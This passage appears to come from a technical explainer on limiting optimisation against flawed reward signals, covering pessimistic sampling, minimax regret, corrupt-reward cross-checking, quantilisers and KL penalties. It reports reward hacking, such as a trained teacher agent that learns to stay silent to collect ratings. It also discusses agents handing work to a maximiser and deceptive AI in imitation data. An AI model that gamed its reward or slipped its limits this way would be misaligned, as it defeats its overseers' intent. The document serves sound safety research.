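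The theorem shows that caution can beat best-of-n. However, the true reward under best-of-n still rises as n grows in this model, so the theorem can't explain a fall like the one from 79.3 to 71.5 percent.

Caution also can't detect an error that is common in ordinary answers. If 20 percent of the language model's answers share a flaw that raises their score from the reward model, the second network will have been trained on many of them and will predict them well, so the penalty on them will be small.

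### Pessimism by random acceptance

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, developed a pessimistic method that chooses at random. Like soft best-of-n, it samples candidates from a base model, but it aims at the linear policy that is best under a chi-squared penalty. That policy never picks an answer scoring below a cut-off.

The method first draws n answers and uses their scores to estimate the cut-off. It then uses rejection sampling, going through a set of candidates one by one and accepting each with a probability proportional to how far its score is above the cut-off. It returns the first answer it accepts, or one more random draw if it accepts none.

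Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the designer sets the penalty so that the cut-off is 0.8. The method always rejects an answer that scores 0.7, has a 50% chance of accepting one that scores 0.9, and always accepts one that scores 1. It accepts one candidate in ten on average, so no answer becomes more than ten times as likely as under the base model.

The further a policy strays from the base model, the further the score can be from the truth, by the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as for chi-squared penalties in general. The method counts as pessimistic because its penalty lowers the policy's estimated value accordingly. Caution, by contrast, assesses each answer separately and can penalise one unusual answer more than another that is equally rare.

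In best-of-n, n controls both how cautious the method is and how much it searches. In Huang and colleagues' method, the penalty's weight sets the caution, and n only determines how closely the method approximates the intended policy. In the 10,000-plan example, as n grows, the average true value approaches 0.71 with the best penalty, but −100 with best-of-n.

Their main theorem compares the method with any other policy the designer might have wanted, whose average density ratio is C. With a well-chosen penalty and enough candidates, the regret is at most a constant times √(C × ε²), where ε² is the average squared error of the proxy reward under the base model. They also prove that every method using the same information has a regret of at least a quarter of this amount on some problem, so only the constant can be improved. Best-of-n generally has a weaker guarantee. If ε shrinks by a factor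 of 1,000, the bound on the pessimistic method's regret shrinks by the same factor, but the bound for best-of-n shrinks by a factor of only about 100, even with the best n.

To get the best guarantee, the designer must choose the penalty using C and ε, which she may not know. The guarantee is also weak when disasters are rare. In the 10,000-plan example, the flawed plan alone makes ε about 1.02, which is more than the whole range of value among the sound plans.

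Huang and colleagues compared the pessimistic method with best-of-8,192 on three sets of questions, using four reward models and answers from Phi-3-Mini. The pessimistic method had the higher average in eight of the 12 comparisons, but the error ranges overlapped in all but one. In that comparison, which used school mathematics questions and the smallest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to the base model, and the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9 percent. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method because they picked the best penalty but kept n fixed at a large value.

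They suspect that the tasks were too simple to show a larger difference. When an answer is either right or wrong, the ideal policy samples the right answers in proportion to their probability under the base model, and their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-n does nearly as well. Yu and colleagues, however, conclude that the method is too conservative in practice and passes over answers that are slightly unusual but better.

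### When planning for the worst case requires a coin

A designer may have several candidate reward functions and no way to tell which is right. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, compare two ways of planning for the worst case. Maximin planning picks the policy whose lowest reward across the candidates is highest. Minimax-regret planning measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible policy under each candidate, and picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

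Suppose a robot can take one of two routes:

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| If the first reward function is right | 1 | 0 |
| If the second is right | 0 | 0.25 |

Either route could be worth 0, so no fixed choice guarantees a reward above 0. If the robot takes route A with probability p, its expected reward is p under the first reward function and 0.25(1 − p) under the second. These are equal at p = 0.2, which guarantees an expected reward of 0.2 under either function.

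The robot's expected regret is 1 − p under the first function and 0.25p under the second. Both equal 0.2 at p = 0.8. The best fixed choice, always taking route A, has a worst-case regret of 0.25. A random choice is therefore best under both standards, but with opposite odds. Maximin gives route B the higher probability to make up for its low reward, while minimax regret gives route A the higher probability because the wrong route loses more reward if the first function is right.

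Pessimism and random choice are thus compatible, and worst-case planning sometimes requires both. But if a third route were worth 0.3 under both functions, the maximin plan would be to take it every time.

Regan and Boutilier's method can find random policies because it searches over visitation frequencies, the expected discounted time a policy spends on each action in each state. These frequencies can represent a policy that divides its time in one state between two actions. The method also requires the adversary to choose a single reward function for the whole run. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) instead lets the adversary respond to each action with the worst case for that action. The best policy in that game is deterministic because random choice doesn't help against an opponent that can wait for the outcome, as with a draw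 among machines.

Some planners rule out random policies. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) uses the same measure of regret for a finite list of possible environments, but defines a policy as a fixed choice of action in each state. In the two-route example, a single policy of this kind can't do better than 0.25.

All these guarantees require the true reward function to be among the candidates. If every candidate gives the flawed plan a score of 2, worst-case planning selects it just as a maximiser would.

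Asking questions can make random choice unnecessary. In the two-route example, one reliable answer to "Is route A worth at least 0.5?" settles which reward function is right. Regan and Boutilier ask such yes-or-no questions about uncertain rewards that strongly affect either the current plan or the adversary's best alternative. In 20 random environments, each with 50 unknown rewards, their method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. About two thirds of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained, but it no longer affected the choice of policy.

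They also tested the method on a problem of dividing computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12 percent of the combinations. These experiments assume that every answer is correct, so they don't show how the method performs when some answers are wrong.

### Seeing a reward from another state

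Everitt and colleagues address that problem with what they call decoupled feedback. The agent can be in one state and receive information about the reward of another, which their basic corrupt reward model doesn't allow. For example, the house robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

Suppose the robot knows that its sensors are faulty in at most one of the two rooms. If its readings in both rooms give the kitchen a reward of 1 and the shower a reward of 0, those values must be correct, since otherwise the sensors would be faulty in both rooms. A robot that observes each room's reward only while in that room couldn't rule out a false reading in one of them.

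The general theorem assumes that the agent can reach every state and that at most q states corrupt the information received there. The agent can learn the true reward of every state if each state's reward is visible from at least one of the following:

- a state that the designers know to be safe
- more than 2q different states

A safe state gives the correct reward directly. Otherwise, the agent takes a majority vote, which doesn't require knowing which states are corrupt. With two corrupt states and five observations from different states, at least three observations are correct, so the majority is correct. With only four observations, the vote could be tied.

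Once the agent has learned the true rewards, it can maximise them without any random draw. Everitt and colleagues prove that their Bayesian agent's average regret per step then falls to zero in the long run. Without decoupled feedback, the same agent could lose 0.99 per step.

The theorem guarantees only that learning takes a finite time. For a five-by-five grid with five actions, the proof's upper limit on the expected time is about 76 million billion steps. An actual search would be much faster, because the proof uses a very crude estimate of how long random wandering takes to reach each state.

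### Which kinds of feedback meet the condition

Everitt and colleagues consider three alternatives to ordinary rewards, including occasional careful evaluation by a human supervisor and learning values from stories. If the supervisor can evaluate any situation while the agent is back in the laboratory, the laboratory serves as the safe state. Stories can describe almost any situation and are available in many places, so a majority vote is realistic.

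Learning from a human expert's actions is less reliable, because a person's actions in one place mostly reveal the value of places reachable from there. Everitt and colleagues give an example with two rooms. In the second room, the robot always perceives the person as trying to stay. Either the person likes that room, or the robot's perception is faulty there and the person is trying to leave. The person's actions have no effect in the first room, so they provide no evidence there. If the robot assigns faulty perception the lower probability, it stays in the second room forever, and its regret is the largest possible if it is wrong.

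Even good coverage doesn't protect against every error. The theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives the information, as with a broken sensor. If people misjudge a situation in the same way wherever the agent asks them, every vote contains the same mistake, and more votes won't correct it. Ensembles have the same problem when their members share an error. Everitt and colleagues accept that irrational experts and mistaken evaluations call for different assumptions.

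### A full solution and a partial one

If two of 100 states are corrupt, a random draw among high-reward states can still lose up to 0.26 per step, however long the agent runs. Cross-checking can reduce the long-run loss to zero, but only if every state's reward can be observed from a safe state or from at least five states. The random draw uses only the ordinary observed rewards, but its guarantee requires that high rewards are common and that the agent can stay in any state. Everitt and colleagues recommend the random draw when richer feedback is unavailable, and note that agents that learn from ordinary rewards are often much easier to build.

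Checking every option may also be unnecessary. In the 10,000-plan example, a designer could have a reliable evaluator examine the top-scoring plan before the agent carries it out. The evaluator would reject the flawed plan and approve the next one, so two checks would be enough to get a true value of about 1. But the evaluator must recognise the flaw without seeing the plan in action, and a persuasive plan might mislead the evaluator as well as receive too high a score.

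Many real systems fall between these cases because the designer can check some rewards but not others. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether a random draw would have a stronger guarantee when feedback almost meets the conditions for cross-checking.

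## Repeated decisions and unsafe base distributions: where the protection weakens

A quantiliser limits the hidden harm from one draw, provided the base distribution is safe on average. But most agents make many decisions, and their base distribution is often a program's imitation of people. In the 10,000-plan example with q = 0.01, the chance of picking the flawed plan is 1 percent in a single draw, but the chance of picking it at least once in 100 draws is 63 percent.

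### A small risk taken many times

If each of n independent draws has probability p of picking the flawed plan, the probability that at least one picks it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| q | Chance in one draw | Chance in 100 draws | Draws needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base distribution) | 0.01% | 1% | 6,900 |
| 0.14 | 0.07% | 6.9% | 970 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 690 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 63% | 69 |

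If the losses add across draws, repetition doesn't change the best setting. It is still q = 0.14, which gives a total value of about 86 over a hundred draws.

But some failures also end the agent's work. Suppose the agent has 10,000 draws to make, and the flawed plan subtracts 100 from its total and makes every later draw worth nothing. At q = 0.14, the agent lasts about 1,400 draws on average and collects a total of about 1,200. An agent that imitates the base distribution collects about 3,100, and the best quantiliser, with q ≈ 0.7, collects about 3,400. When a failure is permanent, an agent that will make more draws needs a larger q.

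### Quantilising each step or the whole plan

A plan usually has many steps. An agent that quantilises each step separately can make each one up to 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. These factors multiply, so a sequence of n steps can become up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely.

Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps, and people take each step one time in ten when it comes up, so they carry out the whole plan once in ten billion attempts. If each harmful step also scores highest at its turn, an agent that quantilises every step at q = 0.1 takes all ten steps every time. An agent that quantilises whole plans at q = 0.1 carries out this plan at most once in a billion attempts. To keep a 100-step sequence less than 10 times as likely as it is among people, the step-wise agent would have to sample from the top 97.7 percent of choices at each step, which barely favours high-scoring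 steps over low-scoring ones.

Quantilising whole plans is hard because a complete plan needs a response to everything that might happen. With two possible observations and two possible actions at each of ten steps, a plan must cover 1,023 situations, so there are 2¹⁰²³ possible plans. The agent can sample plans instead of listing them all, but it still has to predict how each sampled plan would turn out. It also has to keep to the plan it draws, because quantilising again halfway through would multiply the density ratios again.

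Whole-plan quantilising can also lower scores when decisions repeat. MIRI reports that Taylor found that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games, and the sound plans in the example show how this can happen. Suppose an agent has to pick a plan 100 times. If it quantilises each pick at q = 0.1, its plans score 0.95 on average. If it treats all 100 picks as one long plan and draws from the best tenth of such sequences, its plans average only about 0.55. Good and bad picks even out over a long sequence, so even the best tenth of sequences are close to average.

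The step-wise agent's higher score need not mean more risk. If the hidden harm from each pick depends only on that pick, the 1/q bound applies to each pick separately. The total harm over 100 picks is then at most 10 times the base distribution's total, the same limit as for the whole-plan agent. The limit fails when harm comes from a combination of choices. One large sale of shares may do no damage, but 100 in a row could crash the market. If traders make such a sale on a tenth of occasions and selling always scores best, an agent that quantilises each decision at q = 0.1 sells every time.

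### Limiting the time spent in each state

Vanessa Kosoy studied a version of quantilising for agents that move between states, in which the hidden costs belong to the states. The agent compares the share of time it would spend in each state with the share that the base policy spends there, counting later steps for less. If hidden costs average at most k under the base policy, the guaranteed true reward is

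average proxy reward − k × (largest ratio of the two shares of time)

The proof is the same as for the 1/q bound, with states in place of choices. Kosoy calls a policy with the highest guarantee "quantilal".

For example, suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 in a storeroom, 0.9 in a workshop and 0 in a corridor. When people steer it, it spends 1, 9 and 90 percent of its time in these places, and k is 0.01. A robot that stays in the storeroom has a ratio of 100, so its guarantee is 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 0. If it spends 10 percent of its time in the storeroom and the rest in the workshop, it averages 0.91 with a ratio of 10, so its guarantee is 0.91 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.81. This is the best guarantee if the robot can divide its time freely. In practice it has to cross the corridor, so some divisions are impossible, and the best policy may no longer correspond to drawing from a top fraction.

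Computing such a policy is not much harder than ordinary planning. In *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, Kosoy (2018) shows that an algorithm can find one exactly in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Her earlier result only approximated the policy, though to any chosen accuracy. The best policy can use the same probabilities every time it returns to a state, but unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose at random.

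The method assumes a finite number of states and an agent that knows where its actions lead. It covers harm from a combination of actions only if the states record that combination. For the trader's 100 sales to count as harmful, the state would have to include the number of recent sales, and adding such details quickly multiplies the number of states.

### Aiming at a target instead of a high score

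Heitzig and colleagues want to avoid maximisation altogether. Quantilisers still rank choices by a proxy for what the designer wants, whereas *[Aspiration-based designs] 1. Informal introduction* (2024) proposes agents that do without such a proxy. *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* (2024) describes the simplest version, in which the agent tries to make the expected total of some variable equal a given target. At each step, it chooses at random between two candidate actions and sets a new target for the next step.

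Suppose the target for the expected total is 5. If the agent takes action A, it can still reach any expected total from 0 to 4, and if it takes action B, any from 6 to 9. It can choose between them with a fair coin, aiming for 4 after A and 6 after B, which gives an average of 5. After acting, it repeats the calculation with its new target, 4 or 6. Heitzig and colleagues prove that the expected total meets the target whenever the target is feasible.

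A target removes the pressure to keep pushing the score higher, but it doesn't limit density ratios. In the 10,000-plan example, an agent with a target score of 0.9 could take a sound plan worth 0.9. It could also draw the flawed plan, which scores 2, with probability 0.45, and otherwise take a plan that scores 0. Both policies average a score of exactly 0.9, but the second has an average true value of −45.

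The target therefore leaves the agent with many possible policies, and its safety depends on which one it picks. Heitzig (2024), in *[Aspiration-based designs] 3. Performance and safety criteria, and aspiration intervals*, uses this freedom to add safety criteria for choosing the two candidate actions, and replaces the exact target with an interval. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends the approach to several variables at once. With a single variable, the interval can shrink as the agent acts, so that it later aims below the highest value still available. According to the paper, a different rule for passing the interval on would make the agent behave like a quantiliser, but this rule doesn't work with several variables.

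### What a sample of human behaviour can contain

A quantiliser's protection depends on how rare disastrous plans are in its base distribution. If one plan in 100 from that distribution is disastrous and those plans score highest, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks one every time.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) considers how to get a base distribution in practice. A natural way is to train a language model on human writing and ask it to continue a text in which a good person describes how they would do a task. But some of the people it imitates will wrongly believe they are good. Describing the person as extremely capable makes the plans more useful, but it also makes the bad ones more dangerous. As q shrinks, the quantiliser also selects less likely samples, which might include the plan of a deceptive AI posing as a human biologist.

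An imitator that could predict a person's next action with near certainty would also leave a quantiliser with almost nothing to choose from, because the base distribution would put nearly all its probability on that action. The variety in a learned base distribution comes partly from differences between people and partly from the imitator's lack of information, and a quantiliser does not distinguish between the two.

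### Why an imitator leaves room for strange behaviour

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this ignorance can defeat a KL penalty, which limits how far a policy departs from its base distribution. Training makes an imitator give high probability to what people actually do, but the imitator may still give some probability to things people would never do.

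Suppose people never take some action, but an imitator gives it a probability of 0.001 because it hasn't seen enough evidence to exclude it. A policy identical to the imitator has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from human behaviour. Quantilisers have the same weakness. With q = 0.01, a quantiliser built on this imitator could take the action one time in ten, and a bound on the harm people cause wouldn't cover it because people never take that action.

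Cohen and colleagues prove a more specific result about an idealised imitator. This imitator considers every way of behaving that a computer program can describe, and initially gives shorter programs more probability. For each extra bit of length, the probability halves. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrators well so far.
2. Add an exception, so that after some event that has never happened before, the program switches to a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward.
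3. Until that event happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can count against the exception.
4. If the exception adds b bits to the program, the imitator has to give the second program at least 1/2ᵇ times the probability of the first.
5. Once the event happens, an agent can switch to the high-reward policy at a total KL cost of about b bits, however long it then follows that policy.

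More training data doesn't remove the problem, because the exception can still be tied to a rarer event. Cohen and colleagues show that the description length of the simplest new event grows extraordinarily slowly as the data accumulates. They compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem's practical importance depends on how briefly the exception can be described. A description of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of ordinary text, would require 69 nats, the unit of KL divergence when computed with natural logarithms. That is more than three times the largest budget in the paper's experiment. A quantiliser with a moderate q can depart even less from the imitator. If an exception takes 30 bits to describe and the imitator gives it only the minimum probability, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 would follow it at most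 about once in ten million draws. The danger is much greater for an agent that quantilises every step, because its total departure from the imitator keeps growing.

### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues also looked for the effect in a real language model. Mixtral, an open model, played a student and also served as the base policy for an agent trained to play the teacher. A second model rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and these ratings were the agent's reward. Each agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

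The agents with a budget of 20 nats learned to say nothing. When the student was silent too, the rating was a neutral 0.5, and silent turns were so short that the agent could collect many of these ratings. The agents used much of their budget in the first few turns. After that, staying silent used little more of it, because Mixtral by then assigned silence a high probability. The agents also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. The agents with 10 nats learned this behaviour only partly.

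In pairwise comparisons, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the untrained base model's conversations over those of the 20-nat agents 89 percent of the time and over those of the 10-nat agents 85 percent of the time. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of empty turns, even though the KL divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to limit the total divergence over a conversation rather than the divergence per token. The same reasoning applies to quantilising step by step, where a small allowance at each step can add up to a complete change of behaviour.

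A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the base model produces it in one of every 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations with real teachers would consist of repeated silence, so they conclude that the imitator overestimates the probability of simple behaviour. But this is a guess about Mixtral's training data. If badly formatted transcripts with empty turns are common there, Mixtral may be correctly imitating flawed data. The experiment also doesn't test the whole theory. The theorem assumes that the behaviour is simple because it earns the most reward, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't why silence was simple.

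The proposed remedy is an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns to it. If one model assigns two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another assigns 0.5 to both, the imitator uses 0.5 and 0.3. These add up to 0.8, so it asks a person what to do in the remaining 20 percent of cases.

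As long as the correct model is in the set, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the demonstrator does. Limiting how far a policy departs from the imitator therefore also limits how far it departs from the demonstrator, whether the departure is measured by density ratios or KL divergence. The chance that the imitator asks for help falls towards zero over time. But nobody knows how to build such an imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues have no experimental results for it.

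### When the top fraction is a bad place to draw from

Even with a trustworthy base distribution and a carefully chosen q, quantilising helps only if enough high-scoring choices are sound. When every high score comes from a harmful choice, no value of q works, and the designer needs a better way to score choices.

The designer can instead draw from all choices whose score is within some percentage of the maximum. This avoids mediocre choices but makes it more likely that all the remaining ones are harmful. In the 10,000-plan example, only the flawed plan scores within 10 percent of the maximum of 2, so every draw produces that plan. If the designer caps the score at 1, about 1,000 sound plans also qualify, and the average true value rises to 0.85.

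A cap works best when the designer knows that a safe plan can reach it. For example, she could ask an agent to make one paperclip, give no credit for extra paperclips, and leave suitable tools nearby. If one simple, safe plan exists, many similar plans probably do too, so a random draw from the successful plans is likely to yield one of these. Her confidence depends on her ability to predict that the simple plan is safe.

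### Handing the work to a maximiser

MIRI notes that a quantiliser will rarely build a maximiser to do its work if people rarely do so. This protection depends on delegation being rare in the base distribution. If one plan in 100 hands the work to a powerful optimising program and these plans score highest, a 0.01-quantiliser delegates every time. A learned imitator might also overestimate the probability of delegation, since "run this program and follow its advice" is a simple instruction. Even if the chance of delegating is only 1 in 10,000 per decision, an agent has a 63 percent chance of delegating at least once in 10,000 decisions, and once is enough if the maximiser keeps running.

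### The pressure to lower q

A cautious quantiliser can be too weak to do what its operators want. Suppose one plan in 1,000 from the base distribution solves a problem, and the score ranks these plans first. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 solves the problem 1 percent of the time, one with q = 0.01 solves it 10 percent of the time, and one with q = 0.001 always solves it. But lowering q from 0.1 to 0.001 also raises the upper limit on hidden harm a hundredfold.

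Jermyn doubts that the trade is worthwhile. Reaching the best thousandth by sampling takes about 1,000 draws and adds only ten bits of selection, so training a larger model for longer may give more ability for the same amount of computation. A commenter on his post replies that quantilisers are meant to be safer than agents without a human-like base distribution, not safer than the base distribution itself. On that view, a quantiliser should be compared with whatever the operators would use if it failed.

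They could also strengthen the agent without changing q. Another commenter suggests feeding the agent's outputs back into the model that supplies its base distribution, so that the typical quality of work in that distribution gradually improves. If each round replaced the base distribution entirely with the best tenth of the previous one, three rounds would produce a 0.001-quantiliser of the original distribution, even though q would still be 0.1.

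Operators see the benefits of a smaller q sooner than the harm. In the 10,000-plan example, when q is lowered from 0.14 to 0.01, the average value of the sound plans drawn rises from 0.93 to 0.995. A team that tried the new setting 20 times would have an 82 percent chance of never drawing the flawed plan, in which case every result would make the change look like a good idea.
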